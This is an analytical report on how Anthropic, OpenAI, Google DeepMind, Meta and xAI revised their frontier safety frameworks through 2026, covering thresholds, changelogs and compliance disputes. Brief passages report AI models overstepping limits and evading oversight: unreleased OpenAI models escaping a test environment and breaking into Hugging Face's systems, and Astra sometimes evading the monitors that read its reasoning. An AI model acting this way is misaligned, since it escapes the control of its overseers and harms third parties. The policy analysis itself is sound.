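The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a list of dated goals for better safeguards. Anthropic calls them public goals and "not hard commitments". It will grade its progress in public, and says it will try not to make goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". The policy has no comparable rule against weakening Anthropic's own commitments.

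When Anthropic completes or meaningfully modifies a goal, it moves the old text to an archive. One entry in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) concerns red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In February 2026 the company set a goal of developing, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that could defeat its safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It built an automated system, compared it with programmes run between April and September, and recorded the goal as complete on 6 October. The archive preserves the goal's original wording, its target date and how confident the company was at the time. Readers can follow a non-binding goal from start to finish in one place, but there is no such page for the binding commitments removed in version 3.0.

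### Four revisions after 3.0

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could pause even when the policy did not require it. Anthropic said that version 3.0 had also allowed this but that readers had found its wording unclear. The clarification removed no commitments, but it confirmed that pausing was now optional in most circumstances.

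Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust new powers. The Trust can require an outside review of a Risk Report even when the usual conditions for one are not met, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval to choose the reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly. These are the main changes since version 3.0 that give someone other than Anthropic's management a say. The board can remove these powers through the same procedure it used to add them.

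In the entry for version 3.3, Anthropic reported that it had revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The entry does not say that one part of the threshold became harder to meet and the other easier, although the redline would show the changed wording. Under the older wording, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model reached the threshold if it could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and if the weapons were capable of damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The newer wording raises the first requirement, because the model must be able to stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. It lowers the second, because the weapons now need only be capable of consequences comparable to or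 worse than those of COVID-19.

Version 3.4 has the best account of the nine. It lists five changes and explains most of them by comparing them with the old rule. For instance, it discloses that Anthropic will now share fully unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August (2026) also has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report.

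The change to the threshold for automated AI research is the hardest of the five to follow. One way to reach the threshold is for AI to double the rate of progress, which Anthropic defines as fitting two years' progress into one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, the doubled rate is 9 × 9, or 81-fold, a year. Under version 3.1, Anthropic compared the actual rate with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 also requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate Anthropic had seen before AI contributed significantly.

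Suppose that the fastest sustained growth was ninefold a year, but that growth without AI's help would by now have slowed to fourfold. The threshold would be 4 × 4, or 16-fold a year, under version 3.1 and 9 × 9, or 81-fold, under version 3.4. A company growing 20-fold a year would meet the first threshold but not the second. Anthropic explains in the changelog that it wants to capture the start of runaway acceleration, which is not happening if AI is merely making up for a slowdown elsewhere. It gives an example of a case that would no longer count, but does not mention that some duties, including the one to delay in certain situations, depend on the same threshold and would therefore also begin later.

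### The dispute over version 3.0

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that the change was justified because it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors went ahead. Karnofsky objected to rigid commitments more broadly and would have wanted to change them even without competition. An agreement among developers or a law could make a pause commitment reasonable again if competition is the problem, but if nobody can write a good threshold in advance, a law would have the same problem.

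Williams and Freund came to approve of the new version, with reservations, partly for its honesty. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepted the point about honesty and thanked Anthropic for announcing in advance that it would not keep its commitments. He still concluded that Anthropic had "importantly broke[n] promises" people had relied on, and that this would make it harder for developers and governments to trust one another. Two days later, he examined the new document in a second post with the same title. He wrote that he would normally pay closer attention to the exact wording, but saw less reason to when the policy was designed to be flexible and Anthropic could change it at any time.

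The charge about reliance also rests on what Anthropic employees said about the policy. One critic recalled more than a dozen conversations in which employees had described it as binding the company to the mast, like Ulysses passing the Sirens. Karnofsky conceded that it had been easy to get this impression. Anyone who took a job at Anthropic or defended the company on that understanding had relied on such descriptions as well as on the text, which included a clause for amendments.

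The argument resumed in October 2026, when Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI published nine criticisms of Anthropic, including that version 3.0 had abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Amodei replied on 21 October. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility but agreed that Anthropic could have handled some of the other matters better.

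Most of Amodei's answer was a list of nine decisions that he believed had lost the company money or time and made AI safer. They included supporting a California safety law and delaying Mythos, which he thought had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In Fearon's terms, Amodei was appealing to sunk costs after the company had loosened a commitment that tied its hands. Past sacrifices are good evidence of what a company's leaders have valued so far, but weaker evidence of what the company will do when a delay requires a much larger sacrifice, which is the case the original pause commitment was meant to cover.

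### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a pause. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep pace with development. Reports differ on what was delayed. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a six-week delay to a release. A TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) said the six-week delay was to pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, which Anthropic had postponed from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also reported a training delay. Amodei said he might extend the delay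 if he was not satisfied with the company's progress by January.

The timing raises the question of whether the policy had required it. On 9 November Anthropic concluded that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold for automated AI research, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day it told investors, in an amended prospectus, that the company had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that it based this decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

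Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to apply specified safeguards to a model that crossed a threshold of this kind, and stop if it could not provide them or an adequate substitute. Under version 3.4, crossing the threshold makes a model "highly capable", which can trigger an outside review of the next Risk Report. Anthropic would have to delay only in the two situations involving competitors. The first requires clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model. Constantin reports that in October Anthropic had described a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, as nearly matching Mythos at exploiting software flaws, so a commanding lead would have been hard to demonstrate, at least in that field. The second requires strong evidence that all its competitors had adequate safeguards.

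In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called Anthropic's measures "voluntary and unilateral" and hoped to formalise them over time. The Responsible Scaling Policy almost certainly allowed the pause without requiring it.

The pause is still evidence that Anthropic will sometimes slow down when no rule requires it. How much the pause hurt the company is harder to tell. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares rose on the news, while people concerned about AI safety were growing more critical of the company. Anthropic updated its policy page two days later but did not add the pause to the policy. The company can therefore resume releases without amending the text or writing a changelog entry.

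## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has revised its Preparedness Framework only once. It published a beta version on 18 December 2023 and version 2 on 15 April 2025, and Zhu still counted only those two in September 2026. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties, but said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. Axios reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). As of late November, OpenAI does not appear to have published version 3.

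Since April 2025, most arguments about the framework have been over what its words mean. In February 2026 OpenAI released a model under a disputed reading of version 2. That summer another model reached a threshold for which the framework did not yet specify any safeguards.

### How the two versions work

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research unaided. OpenAI would grade each risk as low, medium, high or critical, once for the bare model and once with safeguards. It could release a model only if the grade with safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that grade was high or lower. In one of the document's examples, a newly trained model scores high for persuasion. OpenAI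 adds safeguards, finds that the risk has fallen to medium, asks an outside auditor to confirm this, and releases the model.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and has only two levels, High and Critical. A model at High could significantly increase an existing danger, so before releasing it OpenAI needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model at Critical could create a new kind of danger, so OpenAI needs such safeguards even during development. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

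The Safety Advisory Group, a committee appointed by OpenAI's management, assesses the safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can act without the group, though the board can reverse the decision. Changes to the framework go through the same people. Under the Beta, a team that wanted a change had to submit the new wording with a summary of the evidence for and against it. Version 2 omits this requirement and adds a promise to review the framework at least once a year. Neither version commits OpenAI to giving the public advance notice of a change or a list of what has changed.

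### The twelve-item changelog

OpenAI did publish a list with version 2, as an appendix.

| Item | The change as OpenAI describes it |
|---|---|
| 1 | Clarifies how capabilities, risks and safeguards are related |
| 2 | Defines High and Critical, and drops "low" and "medium" |
| 3 | Gives five criteria for deciding which capabilities to track |
| 4 | Updates the tracked categories, moving persuasion out of the framework and nuclear and radiological risks to a research list |
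| 5 | Creates that list, the Research Categories, for risks that need more study |
| 6 | Gives more detail on how testers draw out a model's full ability |
| 7 | Sets guidelines for the safeguards that each risk needs |
| 8 | Creates formal reports on capabilities and on safeguards |
| 9 | Clarifies how OpenAI will judge whether safeguards work |
| 10 | Gives safety drills a lower priority |
| 11 | Clarifies the focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what already exists |
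| 12 | Clarifies who makes decisions |

The list is informative about the new structure but less reliable about what OpenAI gave up. For item 2, OpenAI explains that the low and medium levels "were not operationally involved" in its work. But medium was the highest level at which the Beta allowed a release. Version 2 replaces that limit with the advisory group's judgement of whether the safeguards are sufficient.

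Part of the reason, given in item 9, is that OpenAI now considers repeating the capability tests on a model with safeguards to be a flawed method. The objection is reasonable, because a model that refuses dangerous requests may score low on such a test even if a determined user could still trick it into helping. However, outsiders can compare a grade with a fixed ceiling more easily than they can check whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

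Item 10 also understates the change. In the Beta, the advisory group was to call for emergency drills, with at least one a year recommended. OpenAI writes that it will "deprioritize" them in favour of continuous testing, but version 2 contains no commitment to hold any.

OpenAI introduces the list with "Key changes include", which implies there are others. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, told readers not to rely on the appendix as a changelog because it was incomplete.

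### Rivals, fine-tuned models and outside access

Version 2 includes a clause, absent from the Beta, that lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm this and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

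Item 11 of the changelog covers this change, but describes it as an approach for "maintaining responsible safeguards" if another company releases such a system. A reader of the changelog alone would not learn that OpenAI's safeguards could become weaker. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), was clearer. It stated that "we may adjust our requirements" and gave the conditions. Comparing OpenAI's safeguards with the other developer's is a weak limit if that developer has almost none, so much depends on how OpenAI judges the overall risk.

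The changelog omits a footnote about models derived from other models. Developers often fine-tune a model, or train it further for a particular purpose. They may also distil it into a smaller model, or quantise it by storing its weights less precisely so that it needs less computing power. Under the footnote, if the original model did not reach High, the derived one will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that its abilities have increased significantly. This saves OpenAI from repeating work on nearly identical models, but somebody must find reason to suspect an increase without the test that might have revealed it.

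OpenAI also narrowed a different commitment about fine-tuning. In the Beta, it promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse, to find out the worst they could do. In version 2, it promises to test a model that rarely refuses, and mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what to do if it plans to release the weights. Item 6 presents the new testing rules as "more detail" and does not mention the narrower role of fine-tuning.

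Another unlisted change concerns outsiders' access to the models. The Beta said OpenAI would "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases". It also said independent auditors would check the company's evaluations, on a schedule set by the advisory group. Under version 2, OpenAI will work with outside evaluators if it decides a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". OpenAI may still give as much access as before, and in August 2026 it promised to let government agencies and safety organisations test its most capable model. But if it gave none, critics could no longer quote a sentence in the framework that required access.

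A comparison of the two texts turns up several smaller changes that are also missing from the changelog:

| Beta | Version 2 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Test again whenever effective compute more than doubles | No numerical trigger | Weaker |
| A model is Critical if it enables anyone to make a known biological or chemical weapon | Enabling people with basic technical training to do so is High | Weaker |
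| A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" | It need only do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Stricter, because a model reaches the threshold sooner |
| The Preparedness team runs the evaluations and reports monthly to management and the board | No mention of the team or a monthly report | Weaker |

The cybersecurity change shows that a developer can also leave a change that strengthens its policy out of the changelog. The change to the preparedness team's role became relevant in August 2026, when the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team and divided its work among existing teams. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for each risk reported to its head of safety. Disbanding the team would have conflicted with the Beta, but version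 2 does not require OpenAI to have one.

### Persuasion, and the reception of version 2

OpenAI openly disclosed the removal of persuasion in the changelog, the announcement and a separate passage of the framework. It argued that persuasion did not meet its criteria, which require a risk to be severe and its harm to be either immediate or impossible to remedy. It also thought many of the problems needed solutions across society. It planned to address them through its Model Spec, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

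*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that experts disagreed about OpenAI's decision on persuasion risk. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, called it a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. A safety researcher at another organisation thought it was reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release and less clearly dangerous than help with weapons. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology worried about a trend of companies giving risks less priority just as their models came closer to posing them.

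Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected to the change on fine-tuned models and wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He also said he was "overall happy" to see the update, which had probably taken a lot of work and "wasn't strictly required". Others praised the clearer risk categories and the attention to models that might copy themselves or evade safeguards.

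In the ailabwatch post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman called version 2 "clearly better" but "totally inadequate". He particularly welcomed its attention to OpenAI's internal use of misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions. He complained that the framework did not say how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. Ten months later, critics accused OpenAI of failing to apply the safeguards against misalignment at all.

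### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released it without the protections against misalignment that the framework required. The allegation mattered legally because California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks.

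The disagreement was about one row of a table in version 2. In the column for required safeguards, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model at this level, and sets no further condition. In the adjacent column, which describes the risks, OpenAI warns that a model able to get around OpenAI's monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

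*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. The company said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only for models that combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test. A spokesperson said OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law.

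OpenAI's reading takes a condition from the description of the risk and applies it to the safeguards. The drafters may have intended this, if they wanted the safeguards only where the whole risk was present. But an appendix to version 2 treats a lack of autonomy as one of several ways to show that a model is safe from misalignment, and suggests tests of long-range autonomy as evidence. A company that relied on a lack of autonomy would then have to show that its evidence was good enough to meet the requirement, whereas under OpenAI's reading the requirement does not apply.

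The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove its claim about autonomy, because an earlier and less capable model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. If the rule was unclear, it added, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, gives the Midas Project's account and reports that Mowshowitz and Adler reached the same view. She also points to a tension within the safety report. OpenAI says in the introduction that it is "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledges on page 29 that these may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

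California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and neither Nolan nor Gallagher reports an official finding. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a company releases a model.

Because the text was public and fixed, critics could quote a rule that OpenAI had published ten months earlier, compare it with the safety report, and make a specific accusation within days of the release. OpenAI had to explain its reading of the rule, and readers could check that explanation against the same table. None of this would have been possible if OpenAI had kept the rule private or changed its wording without changing the version number.

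But OpenAI also got the effect of amending the framework without changing it, by stating the condition in a report about one model. If it had added "only for models with long-range autonomy" to the safeguards column, readers comparing the versions could have found this material change. Zhu's study of revisions excludes reports on individual models, so a change made this way would not affect a developer's silent revision rate.

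### Astra and the Critical threshold

In the summer of 2026 some of OpenAI's unreleased models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra, another model then in development, was not involved. But on 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

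If a model reaches Critical, Version 2 requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework contains no such standard, since its appendices describe only what a High model needs. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it had not done so.

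| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| 7 August | It was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet new, stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Many Astra workloads were still paused, but some training and testing met the new requirements; its largest planned training run was on hold |
| 28 August | It restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | It rated Astra Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release |
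| 3 September | It released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident, so the pause is not clear evidence that the company was following the rule about Critical models.

OpenAI slowed Astra's development but did not stop all of it. Whether this complied with version 2 depends partly on when the duty to halt began. If it began with the formal rating on 1 September, OpenAI could say that it had specified the necessary safeguards by then. If it began on 7 August, OpenAI needs a different defence for the training that continued. The framework requires extra safeguards for models that the company merely expects to reach Critical, but its instruction to halt applies to models that have reached it.

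OpenAI could also argue that its new security controls were the missing standard. Version 2 does not require it to publish the standard or add it to the framework. On this reading, work that met the controls could continue and the rest had to stop, which is what OpenAI says it did. But this reading would let a company end a halt almost immediately by writing a standard and declaring that some of its work met it. The more natural reading is that development stops until a complete standard exists. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements and was still developing its approach.

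The threshold clearly affected what OpenAI did. The company told the public within a day of concluding that Astra might have crossed it, extended its monitoring to all uses of Astra with tools, and delayed parts of the model's development and release. The Beta's wording might have produced a different result. OpenAI's evidence included new attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system, which fits version 2's "many" critical systems better than the Beta's "all software projects". The Beta's other test for Critical, on new strategies for complete attacks, was the same as in version 2.

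Before the release, OpenAI also had to judge that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. It limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to selected testers at first, and reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that tried to trick it, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that, when testers instructed it to, Astra could sometimes evade the monitors that read its reasoning. Outsiders can use that finding to question OpenAI's judgement, but version 2 gives them no measure of how much risk is acceptable.

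OpenAI has since continued to describe its new rules in blog posts. In its August post, it called for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for the safety documents it thinks developers should need before continuing a major training run, and said the company was working on a framework to codify them. Someone who compared only the numbered versions would find no change since April 2025, even though OpenAI had substantially changed how it trains its most capable models.

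### The Model Spec's fuller history

OpenAI keeps a more detailed public history of the Model Spec, its policy on model behaviour. It keeps the text in a public repository and publishes editions at their own dated web addresses.

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework cites the Model Spec twice when it explains how OpenAI will deal with persuasion, but the two citations link to different editions. The main text links to the edition of 12 February 2025, and the changelog links to the edition of 8 May 2024. This small inconsistency is visible because the links use dated addresses. If both had led to a single address for the latest edition, nobody could have told which text OpenAI meant.

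Moving persuasion to the Model Spec also changed the kind of promise OpenAI made. Under the Beta, OpenAI could not release a model with a high enough grade for persuasion until it had reduced the risk. The Model Spec describes how a model should behave once people are using it. Its edits are better recorded, but that does not replace the lost condition on release.

Version 2 of the framework also lists, as a possible safeguard against a misaligned model, a Model Spec that rules out the ways the model could cause severe harm. If OpenAI relied on this safeguard and later loosened the relevant passage of the Model Spec, it could weaken the protection without changing the framework. The edit would appear in the Model Spec repository, but readers would have to know to look there.

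Users can often check whether a model follows the Model Spec by talking to it. They cannot see whether OpenAI ran a required test or which training it paused, so they depend much more on the exact wording of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could keep that text in a public repository too, which would make every edit easy to find. That would not have settled what the table meant for GPT-5.3-Codex, however.

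## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: vague, unlabelled and unexplained revisions

In September 2025 Google DeepMind described some changes to its framework so vaguely that readers could not tell whether they made it stricter or weaker. Meta changed the text of its first framework without changing the version number. xAI has revised its framework four times without explaining any of the revisions. The dates below come mainly from Zhu.

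| Developer | Version | Date | Account of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | First version |
| Google DeepMind | 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Announcement |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Announcement |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Six-item list and a short notice |
| Meta | 1.1 | 3 February 2025 | First version |
| Meta | 1.1, with changed text | By 28 March 2025 | None |
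| Meta | 2 | 7 April 2026 | Change log and announcement |
| xAI | Draft | 10 February 2025 | First version |
| xAI | Draft | 20 February 2025 | None |
| xAI | No number | 20 August 2025 | None |
| xAI | No number | 30 December 2025 | None |
| xAI | No number | 30 June 2026 | None |

### Google DeepMind's "sharpened" definitions

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented version 1.0 of the framework as an approach to future risks from advanced models. One threshold covers models that speed up AI research. Google DeepMind recommends strong security for such models because a thief could use one to build more powerful models.

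Version 3.0 changed this threshold and several related rules. The earlier wording is from version 2.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025), and the later wording is from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025).

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| AI research threshold | Progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
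| Safety case after release | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Oversight | Three named councils | "appropriate governance function" |
| Stopping | A response plan may put deployment or development "on hold" | No such clause |

In version 2.0, "2x" was only an example, but it showed roughly how much acceleration Google DeepMind had in mind, and the dates set the baseline. Version 3.0 gives neither a figure nor a baseline. Suppose that AI progress ran at a rate of 1 from 2020 to 2024, 1.5 in 2025 and 2.1 in 2026, and that AI itself caused the increase. Against the old baseline, progress in 2026 was 2.1 times as fast, which exceeds the 2x example. Under the new wording, Google DeepMind could compare 2026 with 2025 instead and decide that an increase of only 1.4 times was not substantial.

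Google DeepMind also narrowed the threshold from a model that "can or has been used" to cause such an acceleration, in version 2.0, to one that "has been used" to do so, in version 3.0. A model that could speed up research this much therefore no longer meets the definition until somebody has used it that way. Version 3.0 partly explains the change by saying that Google DeepMind does not expect anyone else to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so it may judge a model partly by its own progress. The company also sets alert thresholds, which should warn it before a model reaches the full threshold. Those warnings matter more now that a model reaches the full threshold only after the acceleration has begun.

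The public explanation was brief. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, wrote that the company had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. Most readers would take "sharpened" to mean made more precise, but the research threshold had lost its only number. The word can also mean narrowed, and the new threshold is narrower in one respect. Zhu counts the change as partly announced, because readers could learn that the definitions had changed but not that this threshold had become vaguer.

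The announcement was much clearer about what Google DeepMind had added. It described a new threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. It also said the company would now review safety cases before large internal deployments of models that could accelerate AI research, as well as before external releases. Press coverage had the same emphasis. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation* (2025) put the manipulation threshold first and described the revision as strengthening oversight.

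### Safety cases and councils

A safety case is a reviewable argument that a developer has reduced a model's severe risks to an appropriate level. It can go out of date after a release if users find new ways around the safeguards. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind promised to update the safety case through further attack testing and revisions to its account of the threats. Under version 3.0, it may update the case if monitoring after release shows a need. Google DeepMind does not define its verbs as the IETF does, but changing "will" to "may" still makes updates optional. Version 3.0 also adds a required internal review of any material update.

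Version 2.0 named three councils as examples of the bodies that would approve the company's response when a model reached an alert threshold. It also assigned one of them, the AGI Safety Council, to periodically review how the company was implementing the framework. Version 3.0 names none of them. The councils may still exist and do the same work, and a large company may reorganise its committees too often to list them in a public document.

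A company's framework and its practices can change independently. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) list this as a limitation of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. They also warn that without change logs and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a weaker commitment. The three councils are an example, since a reader cannot tell whether Google DeepMind changed its oversight or only its description of it.

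The announcement did not mention two other changes. Google DeepMind dropped a weak clause, which said only that a response plan "may" include pausing deployment or development. When judging whether a release is safe enough, the company can now also consider whether other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards, in which case its own release may add little risk. Anthropic and OpenAI also have clauses about competitors, but OpenAI must publicly acknowledge when it uses its clause, and Google DeepMind's framework has no similar requirement.

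### The change list in version 3.1

Version 3.0 has a section headed "Past Updates and Changes", but it gives only the numbers and dates of the earlier versions. Google DeepMind had documented a much smaller change more carefully. According to Zhu, it added a page to version 2.0 in March 2025 to record that it had corrected a link.

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the same section lists six changes:

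- new, lower thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- a single category for risks from AI research and from misaligned models, with a process for handling them
- a higher recommended level of security for three kinds of risk
- more detail on risk management
- a description of internal governance
- a glossary

This was a clear improvement. The list is in the framework itself, so readers do not have to find a blog post, and the first three entries are specific enough to lead them to the right passages. The security entry also gives the direction and purpose of the change, which is to improve protection against insiders and non-state attackers. Flynn and colleagues' announcement now also has a short notice about version 3.1, with the date of the update.

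The other entries are less useful. The new description of governance refers to clearly defined responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" but names no council or officer. Google DeepMind also did not restore the "2x" or the dates to its research threshold. Under "more detail on our risk management process", it changed the rule on when it must reassess an updated model.

Under version 3.0, Google DeepMind had to do a further risk assessment if an updated model had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The company explained that such a change might undermine its reasons for thinking the model safe enough. Version 3.1 turned this explanation into a second condition, so a big increase in performance now requires a full assessment only if the company also believes that the increase could undermine those reasons. Under the old wording, outsiders could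 often see from published test scores that an assessment was due, whereas the new condition depends on what the company believes. Google DeepMind could still call the change a clarification, since the purpose of the rule is the same.

Google had faced questions about the old rule two months earlier. Gallagher reports that Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for its Gemini 3 model on 12 February 2026. The update scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of symbolic reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations. A week after the release, Google introduced Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher took this as a sign that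 the new Deep Think had been running on a different model.

Google may well have done the extra evaluations, but the only evidence outsiders had was the spokesperson's statement. Nothing in the public record shows that the episode led to the new condition in version 3.1.

The list also leaves out a change that made the framework stricter. In version 3.0, the conditions for accepting the risk of a model that had crossed a threshold followed the words "if, for example", which left room for other grounds. Version 3.1 has only "if". Another unlisted edit changed a promise that the framework "will be updated at least once a year" to a promise that it "will be reviewed". A company can complete a review without publishing anything, though the change may be sensible because a good policy does not need an annual rewrite. Google DeepMind's website presents version 3.1 as current.

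### Meta's two files labelled 1.1

Meta published version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025. By 28 March it had replaced the file with one that had different text but the same version number. Zhu found two material differences between the files.

Meta's framework originally covered models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. In the replacement, Meta deleted "match or", so the framework covered only models that exceeded those capabilities. This made a large difference because Meta was trying to catch up with its competitors. Under the new wording, the framework would not cover a Meta model that was as dangerous as the best in the world but no more capable.

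The other difference was in the rule on when Meta would not release a model. The rule originally applied if a model gave significant help towards "a catastrophic outcome", but the replacement changed this to "a threat scenario", a particular chain of events that could lead to such an outcome. In one of Meta's current examples, the outcome is that people with little skill obtain known biological or chemical weapons. A corresponding scenario is that small groups gain the scientific ability to complete complex laboratory work.

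This change could make the rule stricter in some cases and looser in others. Testers can more easily show that a model helps with a defined scenario than that it helps cause a catastrophe, so some models might meet the new test sooner. But a model that made a catastrophe possible in a way Meta had not written down would meet only the old test.

The unchanged label hid both differences. If a researcher had written in February that version 1.1 covered models that match the frontier, a journalist who checked in April would have found a version 1.1 that did not cover them, and might have concluded that the researcher had made a mistake.

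Zhu obtained both files from the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of web pages, and calculated a hash, or short fingerprint, of each. Comparing hashes shows that a file has changed, but not whether the change matters. Zhu found nine replacement files from seven developers, and only Meta's contained a material difference. Google DeepMind had corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname, OpenAI had tidied its punctuation, and Microsoft had repaired broken text. xAI had removed one organisation from a list of those that had helped identify topics for its biological weapons filter. A corrected surname does not need a new version number, but if developers routinely replace files under the same label, readers cannot tell from the label when a replacement matters. The publishers of RFCs address this by recording each reissue and keeping the earlier files available.

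Zhu found no explanation from Meta for the replacement. Many of the other edits were harmless, such as a switch to American spelling, so Meta may have regarded the whole revision as tidying up.

### Meta's version 2

Meta documented its next revision much better. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published as version 2 on 7 April 2026, ends with a change log that quotes the old and new measures for each level of risk. "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models, and "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations" for critical-risk ones. According to the log, all thresholds now allow Meta to proceed once it has shown that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Readers can therefore see, without comparing the two versions, that Meta weakened the prescribed responses.

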